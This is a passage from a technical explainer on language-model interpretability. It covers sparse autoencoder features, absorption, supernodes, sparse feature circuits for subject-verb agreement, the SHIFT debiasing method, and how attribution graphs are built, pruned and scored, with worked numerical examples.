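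Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that activated on many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

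So a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found learned computations. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely including a random network as a baseline. Their criticism concerns the scores, and they explicitly do not conclude that SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful features or that they capture nothing beyond what random networks contain.

### Feature splitting and absorption

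A correctly labelled feature may still be narrower than the concept the analyst is looking for. In larger dictionaries, one feature often splits into several more specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found separate features for tokens starting with "l" and with "L" in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs. Splitting like this is usually harmless, since both features are easy to recognise.

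Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when, on some inputs, a specific feature activates in place of a general one and supplies the same information. Another of these SAEs has a feature that seems to detect words starting with S, but on "short", a feature for that word activates instead. Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the word's first letter and ablated the active features one at a time. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. Ablating all of its output except the "starts with S" part had no significant effect, so the "short" feature was supplying the information about the first letter.

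As in the "lion" example, merging the features lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions *s* and *t*, both of length 1, and the word "short" contains each at strength 1. Two separate features each need an activation of 1, so the total L1 penalty is 2λ. A single feature with the direction (*s* + *t*)/√2 reproduces the same vector with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, merging the two doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the general "starts with S" feature is inactive on that word.

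Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Text examples don't reveal absorption because they show where a feature activates, but not where it should have activated but didn't. An analyst who sees that the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short" might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the word's first letter.

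Output features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but each feature activated on only some of the prompts. Features from larger CLTs seemed to be less general. A smaller dictionary might have broader features, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

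### Grouping features into supernodes

Analysts usually work around this by merging related features into a supernode when they study a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three features act on the same later features, so the analyst can treat them as one.

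There is no fixed rule for grouping features. Ameisen and colleagues used similar activating texts, similar promoted tokens or similar connections, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. Their supernode for Michael Jordan even includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed, and they did not measure how coherent their own groups were. With this much freedom, an analyst who already has an explanation in mind can choose groups that fit it, so the groups need to be tested separately.

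Birardi and Paulo use explicit rules instead. They measure each feature's activations on a few prompts related to the original, use fixed thresholds to decide whether it detects a concept or promotes a token, and group features with the same role and name. To test the groups, they suppress the features that represent one US state, its capital or a city in it, amplify the corresponding features for another state, and check whether the model now outputs the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8 per cent of 2,450 pairs of states. Intervening on random features from the same layers worked for 0.7 per cent, and intervening on the features with the most influence on the output worked for 4.2 per cent. Success rates on other subjects ranged from 77.8 per cent for book authors to 18.9 per cent for painters.

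In these figures, a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked, after a search for the right intervention strength. A single intervention chosen in advance would succeed less often. But the tests with random features also allowed several attempts and the same kind of search, so the large gap is good evidence that the groups capture something real. In a smaller comparison with Dallas as the target, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and human-made groups for 38.

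### Describing whole graphs automatically

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate both the grouping and the labelling of an attribution graph's nodes. Their nodes are MLP neurons, mostly from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the procedure doesn't depend on this choice. It starts by computing two lists of numbers for each node on each prompt:

input attribution from token *i* = *x*_i · ∂*m*/∂*x*_i

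output contribution to answer *j* = *m* · ∂logit_j/∂*m*

Here *m* is the node's activation and *x*_i is the embedding of the *i*th token in the prompt. The first list measures how much each token contributed to the activation, and the second measures how much the node raised or lowered each likely answer. Unlike ordinary text examples, the lists can show that a node depends on a distant word. This matters because, after the first three layers of Llama, the eight preceding tokens no longer explained most of a neuron's activation.

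To group the nodes, Arora and colleagues compare each pair's input lists and output lists. If *a* is the similarity of the input lists and *b* that of the output lists, with negative values set to zero, the overall similarity is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). Two nodes that respond to the same words (*a* = 0.9) but push the answer in opposite directions (*b* = 0) get a similarity of 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.45. A clustering algorithm then sorts the nodes into as many groups as the analyst chooses. On questions about state capitals, with 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had opposite effects on every answer, compared with 10 to 23 per cent of pairs under standard clustering methods.

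Finally, language models write several descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs, and other models use these to predict the original numbers. The description whose predictions correlate best with those numbers is kept. On eight groups that people had made by hand, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average, against 0.78 for a human expert's. For outputs, they scored 0.81 against 0.65. The comparison favours the automatic descriptions because each was the best of 20 attempts, as judged by the same score.

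Ablating the groups gave mixed support for the labels. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Ablating "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, as expected if the model still represented the state but no longer retrieved its capital. Ablating most of the other groups had little effect. Arora and colleagues also found groups that strongly affected whether Llama gave harmful medical advice.

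The method worked less well on addition. The neurons were sorted into 256 groups, but the model's top answer to 18 + 24 remained 42 whichever single group was ablated or doubled. The model may spread the calculation over many groups, in which case changing one at a time can't confirm what each does. At least one label was too narrow, since the group called "sums near 42" was also active for sums near 140.

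## Step two for a whole task: circuits of sparse autoencoder features

Step two connects the features into a circuit, either for a single prompt or for a whole task, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits of SAE features for whole tasks. Because MLP neurons may lie between two SAE features, it estimates the interactions between features by running the model on many prompts instead of calculating them from the weights.

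### From activations to candidate nodes

An SAE reconstructs an activation vector only approximately. To avoid studying a damaged model, Marks and colleagues add back whatever the SAE missed:

*x* = *D a* + *c* + *ε*

The first two terms are the SAE's reconstruction, *x̂*, and *ε* is the error term, *x* − *x̂*. The right-hand side equals *x* exactly, so the model's output stays the same. Each feature and each error term at each token is a candidate node. A circuit can include an error term that matters, but the analyst can't interpret it, since it is the part of the vector that the features don't explain.

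They applied this to two models. For Pythia-70M, which has six layers, they trained SAEs on the embeddings and on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. These SAEs explained 83 to 99 per cent of the variance. For Gemma 2 2B, they used the published Gemma Scope SAEs.

### Estimating how much each feature matters

The analyst now needs pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, and a score for the model's output. Take the pair "The parents" and "The parent". A suitable score *m* is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A feature's effect is the change in this score when the analyst runs the model on "The parents" but patches in the feature's activation from "The parent". If *a* is the original activation and *a*′ the patched one,

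effect = *m*(prompt with *a* replaced by *a*′) − *m*(prompt)

Patching one feature at a time would take too long. The Pythia SAEs together have about 1,860 active features per token, so a six-token prompt would need more than 11,000 runs, and the dataset contains hundreds of prompts.

Gradients give a quick estimate for all features at once. The gradient ∂*m*/∂*a* is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes, so

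effect ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*m*/∂*a*

Researchers call this attribution patching. It takes two forward runs and one backward run, but it assumes that the gradient is the same all the way from *a* to *a*′. Integrated gradients is a slower method that averages the gradient over several points along the way. Marks and colleagues use ten:

effect ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) × (1/10) × Σ ∂*m*/∂*a*

The sum is over the gradients at the activations *a*′ + α(*a* − *a*′), for α = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9.

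An invented example shows why this can matter. Suppose a feature for plural subjects has an activation of 4 on "The parents" and 0 on "The parent". Each unit of activation up to 3 adds 2 to the logit difference, and anything above 3 adds nothing. The logit difference is 3 at an activation of 4 and −3 at an activation of 0, so the true effect of patching is −6, enough to change the answer from "are" to "is". But the gradient is zero at an activation of 4, so attribution patching would estimate an effect of zero and the analyst would discard the feature. Integrated gradients takes the gradient at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The gradient is 2 at the eight points below 3 and zero at the other two. The average is 1.6, so the estimated effect is −4 × 1.6 = −6.4.

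Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching on 30 prompts. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it for their circuits.

Attribution patching can fail much more badly on other units. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested it on whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, using a task in which the model must identify who receives an object. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.006 with the effects of real patching. Their method, RelP, treats attention patterns and normalisation factors, among other things, as constants in the backward run, which raised the correlation to 0.956. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP produced circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, using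 as much compute as ordinary attribution patching.

### Adding edges and averaging over the dataset

The analyst estimates the effect of an edge in a similar way. For an edge from an earlier feature with activation *u* to a later one with activation *v*,

edge effect ≈ (*u*′ − *u*) × ∂*v*/∂*u* × ∂*m*/∂*v*

The middle term includes only the direct influence of *u* on *v*, because the analyst treats every node between them as constant. Suppose patching lowers *u* by 4, each unit of *u* directly adds 0.5 to *v*, and each unit of *v* adds 1 to the logit difference. The edge then has an effect of −4 × 0.5 × 1 = −2.

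The analyst then averages the effects over the dataset. If all the prompts follow one template, the words in a given position play the same role, so the analyst averages each feature's effects separately for each position. The same feature at two positions counts as two nodes. In ordinary text, a position has no consistent role across prompts, so the analyst first sums a feature's effects over all the tokens in a prompt and then averages over prompts. The resulting circuit has one node for each feature and doesn't show where in the text the feature acted.

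The circuit consists of the nodes and edges whose average effects, ignoring the sign, exceed chosen thresholds. For one of the Pythia circuits, Marks and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges. Lower thresholds generally produce a circuit that is more faithful but larger and harder to read.

### Circuit faithfulness and completeness

Two scores measure how well the chosen nodes account for the model's performance. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit, *M*∖*C* everything outside the circuit, and ∅ the empty circuit. Write *m*(*C*) for the average score when the analyst keeps the nodes in *C* and sets all the others to their average activations, and likewise for the rest. Then

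circuit faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

circuit completeness = (*m*(*M*∖*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Suppose the whole model favours the correct verb by an average logit difference of 3. The difference is 0.5 when every node is set to its average, 2.5 when only the circuit is left intact, and 0.75 when only the circuit is ablated. Faithfulness, which is ideally 1, is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.8. Completeness, which is ideally 0, is (0.75 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.1.

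A circuit can score well on faithfulness but poorly on completeness. If the logit difference were still 2.5 after ablating the circuit, faithfulness would still be 0.8, but completeness would also be 0.8. The circuit could do most of the task on its own, but so could the rest of the model, and an analyst who looked only at faithfulness would miss this second mechanism.

### Results on subject-verb agreement

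Marks and colleagues tested the procedure on four sentence structures. In each pair of prompts, the noun that the verb has to match is singular in one prompt and plural in the other.

| Structure | Prompt | Other prompt in the pair | Correct verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
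| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

This has become a standard benchmark. Each structure has 300 pairs for finding a circuit and 40 other pairs for testing it, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

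Feature circuits needed about 100 nodes to account for most of Pythia-70M's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma 2 2B's. Circuits built from what Marks and colleagues called neurons needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for just half. There was a similar gap in completeness, as ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, while doing so with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. Using the same Pythia SAEs, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found that about 100 features accounted for most of the performance and about 1,500 neurons for half.

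The comparison was unfair to neurons partly because the feature circuits could include error terms, and a single error term is a whole vector, which can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues repeated the test without error terms. Removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but also removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness a circuit could reach. The features alone therefore didn't carry everything the model needed for the task. The completeness result is more secure, because ablating a few nodes eliminated performance even when all the error terms stayed in place.

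The other problem is that Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation vector, including coordinates of the residual stream and of a layer's output, rather than for the hidden units of the MLP layers. Arora and colleagues later found that circuits of hidden units can be as small as circuits of SAE features. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an agreement circuit in Pythia-1B with only 18 neurons and one attention head, though it doesn't present this as the complete mechanism.

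Marks and colleagues also scored only the last two thirds of each circuit, because features in the early layers often respond to particular words, and the test prompts use different words from those used to find the circuits. The results therefore don't test how the model first detects that a noun is plural.

### Reading the agreement circuits

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to get circuits small enough to label by hand. The higher threshold left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma for agreement across a relative clause. In this task, the model has to match the verb after "The athlete that the managers like" to "athlete", although "managers" is closer.

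Both circuits contain features that detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Some of these lead directly to features that promote verbs of the same number. Others act through features that detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and attention then moves information about the subject to the last token of the clause. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase but switch off on singular phrases inside it. In each model, the circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share more than 85 per cent of their features, so the models seem to process the two structures in much the same way.

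This is a plausible mechanism, and the analyst didn't have to guess it in advance. But each of these small circuits has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so about four fifths of the performance depends on nodes outside the circuit people can read.

The features were easier to interpret than the neurons. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable each feature or neuron was from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen Pythia features averaged 52.8, and the most important features for agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3. The corresponding averages for neurons were 32.6 and 30.2.

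### SHIFT: deleting features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to correct a model. Their method, SHIFT, applies when a classifier has learned to rely on something irrelevant that can't be distinguished from the intended signal using the training data. A person reads the labels of the features in the classifier's circuit and ablates those that shouldn't matter.

They tested it on short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. The classifier had to distinguish professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could get every answer right during training by relying on gender alone. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

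The classifier was linear and read the language model's activations, averaged over the text. Because there were no pairs of prompts this time, Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. The circuit had 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features to be irrelevant to the profession, including one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women. They ablated these features and then, as an optional last step, retrained the linear classifier on the same biased data.

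The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test data. The gender columns show how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50 is ideal. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
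| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Best features ablated | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Best neurons ablated | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
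| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though SHIFT used no balanced data. In Gemma, ablation alone removed the classifier's reliance on gender but also made it worse at recognizing professions, and retraining repaired this. A rival method, the concept bottleneck, restricts the classifier to comparing each text with 20 relevant keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It did well, but not as well as SHIFT with retraining.

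In the rows for the best features and neurons, the units to ablate were chosen using balanced test data instead of human judgment. In Pythia, the human choices were at least as good. Ablating neurons worked much worse even with the balanced data, because the neurons most involved in recognising gender also helped to recognise professions.

However, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too easy to be a good test. It reports that ablating only the 10 Pythia features at the embeddings, before the model has done any computation on the text, gave an accuracy of 85.6 per cent, against 88.5 per cent for all 55. A much simpler method, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training texts, gave an accuracy of 93.7 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2 per cent without an SAE. That classifier read an earlier layer than the one Marks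 and colleagues used, and at their layer deleting words gave only 86.5 per cent.

The experiment shows that people can identify and remove an unwanted signal by reading feature labels, but not that this requires a circuit. SHIFT's advantage over deleting words is that nobody needs to know in advance what the unwanted signal is. Harder tests are needed to show whether it works when the signal isn't tied to particular words. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic score for SAEs, and *SAEBench* (2025) applies such a score to Bias in Bios and Amazon reviews. But the automatic version can select features using labels for the unwanted signal. When it does, it measures how cleanly an SAE separates a known signal, not whether a person could discover an unknown one.

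### Finding tasks automatically

People chose the tasks in these experiments, but Marks and colleagues also built a pipeline that finds tasks automatically in ordinary text. It searches a large text collection for tokens that Pythia-70M predicts correctly and with high confidence. It leaves out cases where the same two-token sequence occurred earlier in the text, since the model could be copying. The pipeline represents each remaining case with a vector that describes the model's internal state, such as the activations of its SAE features or the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights. A clustering algorithm then groups cases with similar vectors. The pipeline uses each cluster as a dataset and builds a circuit for it by estimating the effect of setting each feature to zero.

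This produced thousands of clusters and circuits. In one cluster, the model continues numbered sequences such as "Step 1", "Step 2", "Step 3". The circuit contains features that detect a repeated pattern and copy a particular number from it, and features that advance a number or letter to the next one. Together, these features lead the model to predict "4" after the next "Step".

The pipeline's main advantage is that it found this mechanism without anyone having to suspect it beforehand. But most of the thousands of circuits it found have no labels, and Marks and colleagues describe evaluating them as an open problem, so the circuits are best treated as hypotheses to check.

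### What the dataset determines and averaging hides

The pairs of prompts determine what a circuit can contain. If a feature has the same activation on both prompts, then *a*′ − *a* is zero and so is its estimated effect, even if the model's output depends on it. For example, a feature that makes the model predict a verb after "The parents" might be equally active after "The parent". The circuit would then omit this feature, and would explain the choice between "are" and "is" but not why the model predicts a verb at all. The faithfulness score wouldn't reveal the gap, because setting such a feature to its average barely changes its activation.

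Without pairs, the analyst can set features to zero, as in SHIFT. This method includes features that the pairs would cancel out, but it no longer isolates one difference between inputs. With or without pairs, the analyst needs a set of prompts on which the model shows the same behavior, and a score that measures that behavior. For a long, open-ended answer, there is no obvious score equivalent to "are" minus "is".

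The circuit can also omit features that matter on particular prompts, because effects are averaged across prompts. A feature that raises the score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero. A feature with an effect of 2 on one prompt in 30, and no effect on the rest, averages about 0.07. A threshold of 0.1 would exclude both.

Averaging can also merge separate mechanisms. In another of the automatically found clusters, Pythia-70M predicts "to" before a verb. The cluster's circuit contains one mechanism for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another for sentences with an object in between, as in "They asked us to". The combined circuit doesn't show which mechanism produced the answer on a given prompt.

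Methods of finding circuits that take less computation don't remove this limitation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses linear regression to predict the activations of later features from those of earlier ones, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. This method needs no patching or gradients through the model, but the statistical dependencies it finds may not be causal. It also produces one circuit for a whole task, which Yin and colleagues describe as complementary to graphs for individual prompts.

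## Step two for a single prompt: attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. The analyst needs only that prompt, without a set of similar prompts or a paired prompt. Because the method doesn't average over prompts, it can't merge separate mechanisms. The graph's nodes are the features active on the prompt, the prompt's tokens, the likely outputs and the dictionary's errors. Its edges give the direct effect of each node on later ones. Dunefsky and colleagues built such graphs from per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to cross-layer transcoders and added the error nodes.

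### Building the local replacement model

A replacement model, with features in place of all the MLP layers, is too inaccurate to study directly. On a single prompt, however, the analyst can measure its errors and cancel them. The procedure, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets out in detail, has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
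2. Replace each MLP layer with transcoder features.
3. At every layer and token, add an error vector, which is the original MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction of it.
4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

The result is the local replacement model, whose activations and logits all match the original model's exactly on this prompt. The error vectors guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are good. If every feature stayed at zero, the error vectors would equal the MLP outputs, and the match would still be exact. With a good dictionary, the features account for most of the MLP outputs and the errors are small.

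The local replacement model also matches the original model only on this prompt, since another prompt would need different error vectors. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges elsewhere. Even on this prompt, the two models may reach the same output by different mechanisms, so researchers need to test the graph with perturbations.

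The local replacement model is designed to make the interactions between features linear. In the original model, they are nonlinear because attention patterns are computed nonlinearly, normalisation divides each vector by a number that depends on the vector itself, and MLP neurons apply a nonlinear function. Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation divisors turns the first two into multiplication by constants. For example, if normalisation divides the stream by 5 on this prompt, the local replacement model divides every contribution by 5 whatever else changes. In the original model, removing a large contribution would usually change the divisor too. Transcoder features bypass the MLP neurons, so the neurons' nonlinearity no longer affects the interactions between features.

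The only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation function, so the input to that function is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information attention heads move between tokens, but not why they attend where they do.

### Calculating the edges

For a source feature *s* and a later target feature *t*, the edge is

edge(*s* → *t*) = *a*_s × Σ_ℓ (*J*_ℓ *d*_s,ℓ) · *e*_t

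Here *a*_s is the source's activation, *d*_s,ℓ is the decoder column the source uses to write to layer ℓ, and *e*_t is the target's encoder row. The sum covers every layer that the source writes to before the target reads. With per-layer transcoders, there is only one such layer.

The matrix *J*_ℓ carries the source's output along the frozen paths to the target's input. At each step, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's attention weight and output-value map. *J*_ℓ adds up all these paths, including those through several heads, but excludes paths through other features, which appear in the graph as chains of edges.

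The formula needs only small changes for the other kinds of edge. If the source is a token, its embedding replaces the source's activation and decoder, and if the source is an error node, the error vector replaces them. If the target is an output token, the vector that produces its logit replaces the encoder row. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* first subtracts the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, to exclude effects that raise every logit equally and so don't change the probabilities. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there.

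A small invented example shows the arithmetic. All the nodes are on one token, so the frozen paths leave the vectors unchanged. Source A has an activation of 2 and decoder vector (1, 0). Source B has an activation of 1 and decoder vector (0.5, 1). The error vector is (0.5, −0.5), and target feature T has encoder vector (0.6, 0.4).

| Source | Vector it writes | Edge to T |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
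| B | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.7 |
| Error | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 |

The edges add up to 2.0, which is T's total input. If A were on an earlier token, its edge would depend on attention. Suppose one head attends to that token with a weight of 0.25, and the head's output-value map swaps the two coordinates. A's output of (2, 0) would arrive as (0, 0.5), and the edge would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

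Now suppose that T fires only if its input exceeds 1. With an input of 2.0, its activation is 2.0. Removing B leaves an input of 1.3, so T stays active and its activation falls by 0.7, which matches B's edge. Removing A leaves an input of 0.8, which is below the threshold, so T's activation falls by the full 2.0, even though A's edge is only 1.2. The edges correctly divide up T's input, but they don't show what T would do without one of its sources.

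The threshold can also cause the graph to omit a step. If another feature had contributed −1.5, T's input would have been 0.5 and T would have been inactive. Attribution graphs normally contain only active features, so both T and its suppression would be missing. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes find inactive features on a similar prompt where they are active, then add them to the graph by hand.

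One backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that does this for models with up to 14 billion parameters. By default, the library traces back from the most likely next tokens, using enough to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. It can also trace back from the difference between two logits, such as "are" minus "is". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Building a graph took seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

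These edges are exact for the local replacement model, whereas Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate their edge effects. The exact edges describe the original model only to the extent that it works in the same way as the replacement model.

### Indirect influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important nodes, the analyst has to consider indirect paths to the output as well as direct edges, because a feature may affect the output entirely through other features.

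Ameisen and colleagues first replace each edge with its absolute value and divide by the total input to the receiving node, so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. In the example, A provides 0.60 of T's input, B provides 0.35 and the error node 0.05. Suppose the rest of the graph looks like this:

| Receiving node | Shares of its input |
|---|---|
| Output | T 0.75, A 0.25 |
| T | A 0.60, B 0.35, error 0.05 |
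| A | tokens 0.90, error 0.10 |
| B | tokens 0.80, error 0.20 |

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. A's influence is 0.25 directly plus 0.75 × 0.60 through T, or 0.70. B acts only through T, so its influence is 0.75 × 0.35, or about 0.26.

For a large graph, matrix algebra does the same calculation. Let *N* be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source. *N* contains all paths of one edge, *N*² adds up the paths of two edges, and so on:

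influence = *N* + *N*² + *N*³ + … = (*I* − *N*)⁻¹ − *I*

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The graph has no loops, so the series ends once the powers exceed the length of the longest path. If the graph has several output tokens, the analyst averages their rows, weighting each by the token's probability.

Influence is computed from absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish promoting an answer from suppressing it. Two features that contribute +1.2 and −1.2 to the same node cancel out, but both count as influential. The analyst has to check the signed edges to see the direction of each feature's effect.

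### Pruning

Pruning first keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80 per cent of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by its share of the receiving node's input, multiplied by that node's influence, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98 per cent of the total score. With these settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically kept about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They chose the thresholds by hand, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 95 per cent for edges.

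One example shows the results of different node thresholds for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The graph completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph still accounts for.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
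| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses little, but the next cuts lose much more. A person can read the whole 27-node graph in one sitting, but it leaves over 40 per cent of the important nodes' input unaccounted for.

An analyst can also get a smaller graph by training a sparser dictionary. Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues, in a joint report on circuit tracing by researchers from five organisations, recommend combining this with pruning. In experiments with CLTs, relying only on a sparse dictionary gave worse graphs of a given size than pruning a less sparse one, but pruning too heavily also made the graphs worse. They estimate that a dictionary should have roughly five to ten times as many active features as the analyst wants in the final graph.

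### Scoring how much the graph explains

Two scores measure how much the features, rather than the errors, account for the output. The graph completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that originates at tokens rather than error nodes. Both scores are ideally 1. After pruning, the removed nodes count as errors.

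In the example, the non-error shares are 0.95 for T, 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B. Their influence-weighted average is about 0.91. The replacement score is lower, at 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.80 ≈ 0.84.

The replacement score is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. It is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output, with each step chosen according to the shares, ends at a token rather than an error node. If every node gets 80 per cent of its input from features and tokens, a path of two edges avoids error nodes with probability 0.8², or 0.64, and a path of four edges with probability 0.41. Long chains of features therefore lower the replacement score even when features and tokens supply most of each node's input.

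This helps to explain why CLTs score better than per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features in each dictionary:

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Analogy between capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Graph completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
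| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Each figure in the table comes from a single example graph, and the "average" path length is an average over the paths in one graph, so the table doesn't show how large the gap usually is. But Ameisen and colleagues also compared average scores over 260 prompts, and CLTs again had a clear advantage. Switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change they made to the method. Shabalin and colleagues also found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with equal numbers of parameters, though per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

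Shorter paths aren't always more accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT graph reduces to features in the first layer. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement, so if the original model works this way, the CLT graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

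Skip transcoders do less well on these scores than on reconstruction error. On GPT-2, Shabalin and colleagues found that adding a skip connection lowered the error but generally also lowered the replacement score. They suspect that the connection carries forward errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, the skip connection seemed to help somewhat, but less than using a CLT.

Scores from different projects are hard to compare, because they depend on the model, the prompts, the number of active features and the amount of pruning. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and graph completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Zhuo and colleagues compared four sparsity rules on a larger model and found replacement scores of around 0.6 and completeness scores of around 0.9. The completeness scores of the four rules differed by only 0.013, so this measure barely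 distinguished them.

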